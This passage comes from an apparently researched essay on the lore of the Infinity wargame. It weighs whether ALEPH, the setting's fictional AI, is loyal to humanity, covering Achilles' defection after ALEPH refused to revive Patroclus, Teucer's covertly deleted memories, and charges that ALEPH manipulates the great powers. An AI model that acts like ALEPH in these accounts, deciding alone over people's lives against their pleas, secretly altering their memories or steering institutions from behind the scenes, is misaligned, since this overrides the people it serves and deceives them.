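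Friendly behaviour is poor evidence of friendly motives, since the Evolved Intelligence can also be friendly when that serves its purpose. But the two intelligences treat people differently. The closest ALEPH comes to absorbing anyone is taking posthumans into its network, which Sephyr describes as raising the best and brightest to electronic immortality. The posthumans keep their own personalities. A Nomad might still call this absorption, but ALEPH has worked with humanity for years without absorbing it.

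ALEPH's war with the Evolved Intelligence is weak evidence that ALEPH is loyal to humanity. The Evolved Intelligence means to assimilate ALEPH along with everyone else, so an entirely selfish ALEPH would fight just as hard. Sephyr also wonders whether ALEPH is defending humanity or just itself.

### Achilles changes sides

Well after the sourcebook came out in 2019, Corvus Belli published a story in which Achilles, ALEPH's foremost Recreation, joins the Evolved Intelligence. He had been the leader ALEPH sent wherever it wanted brute force, and the symbol of its fight against the Evolved Intelligence. His defection gives ALEPH's doubters much stronger evidence than they had before.

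Achilles' quarrel with ALEPH begins with the death of his friend Patroclus. *Miniature wargame Infinity brings Achilles' boyfriend back from the dead* (Linward, 2026), a sponsored article about Corvus Belli's miniatures, explains that Patroclus died while boarding a Combined Army fleet. Ordinarily he would have come back in a new body. But ALEPH feared that the Evolved Intelligence, which can subvert almost any Cube, could use his old body to turn his backup into a double agent. ALEPH kept the backup in storage despite the pleas of his fellow soldiers.

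The refusal had precedent. The players' FAQ mentions two earlier heroes, Menelaus and Odysseus, who fell while fighting the Combined Army on the planet Paradiso. A rule called Directive 7 required their backups to be destroyed because of suspected alien tampering, so ALEPH treated Patroclus leniently by comparison. In PanOceania a human institution decides who may return from the dead, but within the Steel Phalanx the decision seems to have been ALEPH's alone.

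A Corvus Belli blog text, reposted by o12podcast in *Infinity Lore*, tells the rest from Achilles's side. He was used to getting his way and took the refusal as a betrayal. Pandora, who also felt betrayed by ALEPH, suggested that he return to the fighting and regain ALEPH's trust, and that they later take the backup and expose ALEPH. Then events on Concilium Prima, O-12's home planet, made the Evolved Intelligence willing to talk. Achilles agreed to represent it in the Human Sphere and to guarantee that its interests would align with humanity's.

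In Linward's shorter version, Achilles seizes the backup in a raid before making the deal. Patroclus now has a new body full of alien technology and belongs to Next Wave, a human force within the Combined Army. *Infinity's Combined Army Greets The Next Wave Action Pack!* (brennon, 2025) lists its other members as veterans of Paradiso, criminals, resistance fighters and people with alien enhancements. Patroclus works for the Evolved Intelligence largely because ALEPH refused to revive him, fearing that he would end up working for it.

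The blog text almost certainly dates from autumn 2025, though the exact date is uncertain. The Next Wave miniatures went on pre-order that October. *Infinity's Achilles Joins The Combined & More Minis For Infinity* (brennon, 2025) described the new Achilles in very similar words on 7 November. Asmodee Canada, which includes a passage from the same text, gives the miniature's release date as 15 December. The story therefore doesn't show what the sourcebook's writers had in mind in 2018.

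Achilles' testimony is vivid but vague. He calls ALEPH the puppet master of the great powers and accuses it of treating human lives as ones and zeros. He promises to reveal a hidden truth about it but never specifies what it is. He is also grieving a friend and holds a grudge, and he has accepted a guarantee from an intelligence known for absorbing its allies. Some players are unimpressed with him, and Goonhammer's *Infinity Reviews* introduces him as a "traitorous himbo".

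His central complaint is also milder than the Nomads'. He says that ALEPH sacrifices people for a greater good that only ALEPH can understand, so he concedes that it is pursuing one. His view is closer to the players' middle reading than to the belief that ALEPH simply wants control.

Teucer, another deserter from the Phalanx, has a more specific grievance. According to Linward, technicians deleted some of Teucer's memories each time they helped resurrect him. He has since discovered that the missing memories all concern a mission to secure alien artefacts. Linward doesn't reveal who ordered the deletions or why. Secret missions can justify much secrecy, but it is hard to trust an employer that erases a soldier's memories without telling him.

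ALEPH has continued to revive people who are useful to it. In an Asmodee Canada product text for May 2026, ALEPH brings back Thamyris, the Phalanx's poet, propagandist and hacker, to fill the gap left by Pandora. He too had fallen fighting the Combined Army. The text doesn't explain why his backup was safe when Patroclus's wasn't. Perhaps the aliens never captured his body.

Corvus Belli's 2026 faction page still describes ALEPH as humanity's great ally, a kind of Big Brother whose sole purpose "seems to be helping us", rather than adopting Achilles's view. The page mentions the invasion of Concilium Prima, so the description isn't simply left over from before the latest war, although placeholder text elsewhere suggests that the page is unfinished. The word "seems" leaves room for doubt, as does the comparison with Big Brother, the all-seeing, oppressive ruler in George Orwell's *Nineteen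 Eighty-Four*.

ALEPH's quarrel with the Nomads also continues. In May 2026, Bell of Lost Souls reported on Operation Mazebreaker, a two-player starter set in which ALEPH and the Nomads race for alien technology in a labyrinth beneath a moon. The Nomads want it for survival, and ALEPH wants it to preserve order. ALEPH's declared aim here matches that of its supervisor, O-12, which promotes order "above all" according to Modiphius's description of its O-12 book, posted on Miniature Market.
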